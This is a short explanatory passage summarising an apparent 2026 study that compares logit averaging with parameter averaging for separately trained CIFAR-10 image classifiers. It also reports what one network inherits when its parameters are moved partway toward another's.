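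Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points rather than a common base. They formed 50 pairs and reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other. Single networks were 95.0% accurate. Averaging the logits, which gives the weighted product, raised accuracy to 95.8%, while the best parameter average reached only 95.2%. Near either original network, the two methods moved the logits in very different directions. The predictions of the parameter-averaged network also stayed much further from those of the equal-weight product than the predictions of logit averages with unequal weights did.

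They also moved the parameters of a network A a tenth of the way towards those of a network B, to see what A would inherit. The label changed on about 120 of 10,000 test images, and for most of these the new label was A's own second choice. Where the change corrected a mistake, the new label was B's first choice for about 41 images. But it was also the first choice of an unrelated third network for about 39 of them, so A inherited almost nothing specific to B. This is only indirect evidence about language models fine-tuned from one base, because the small-change argument doesn't cover networks trained separately from scratch.
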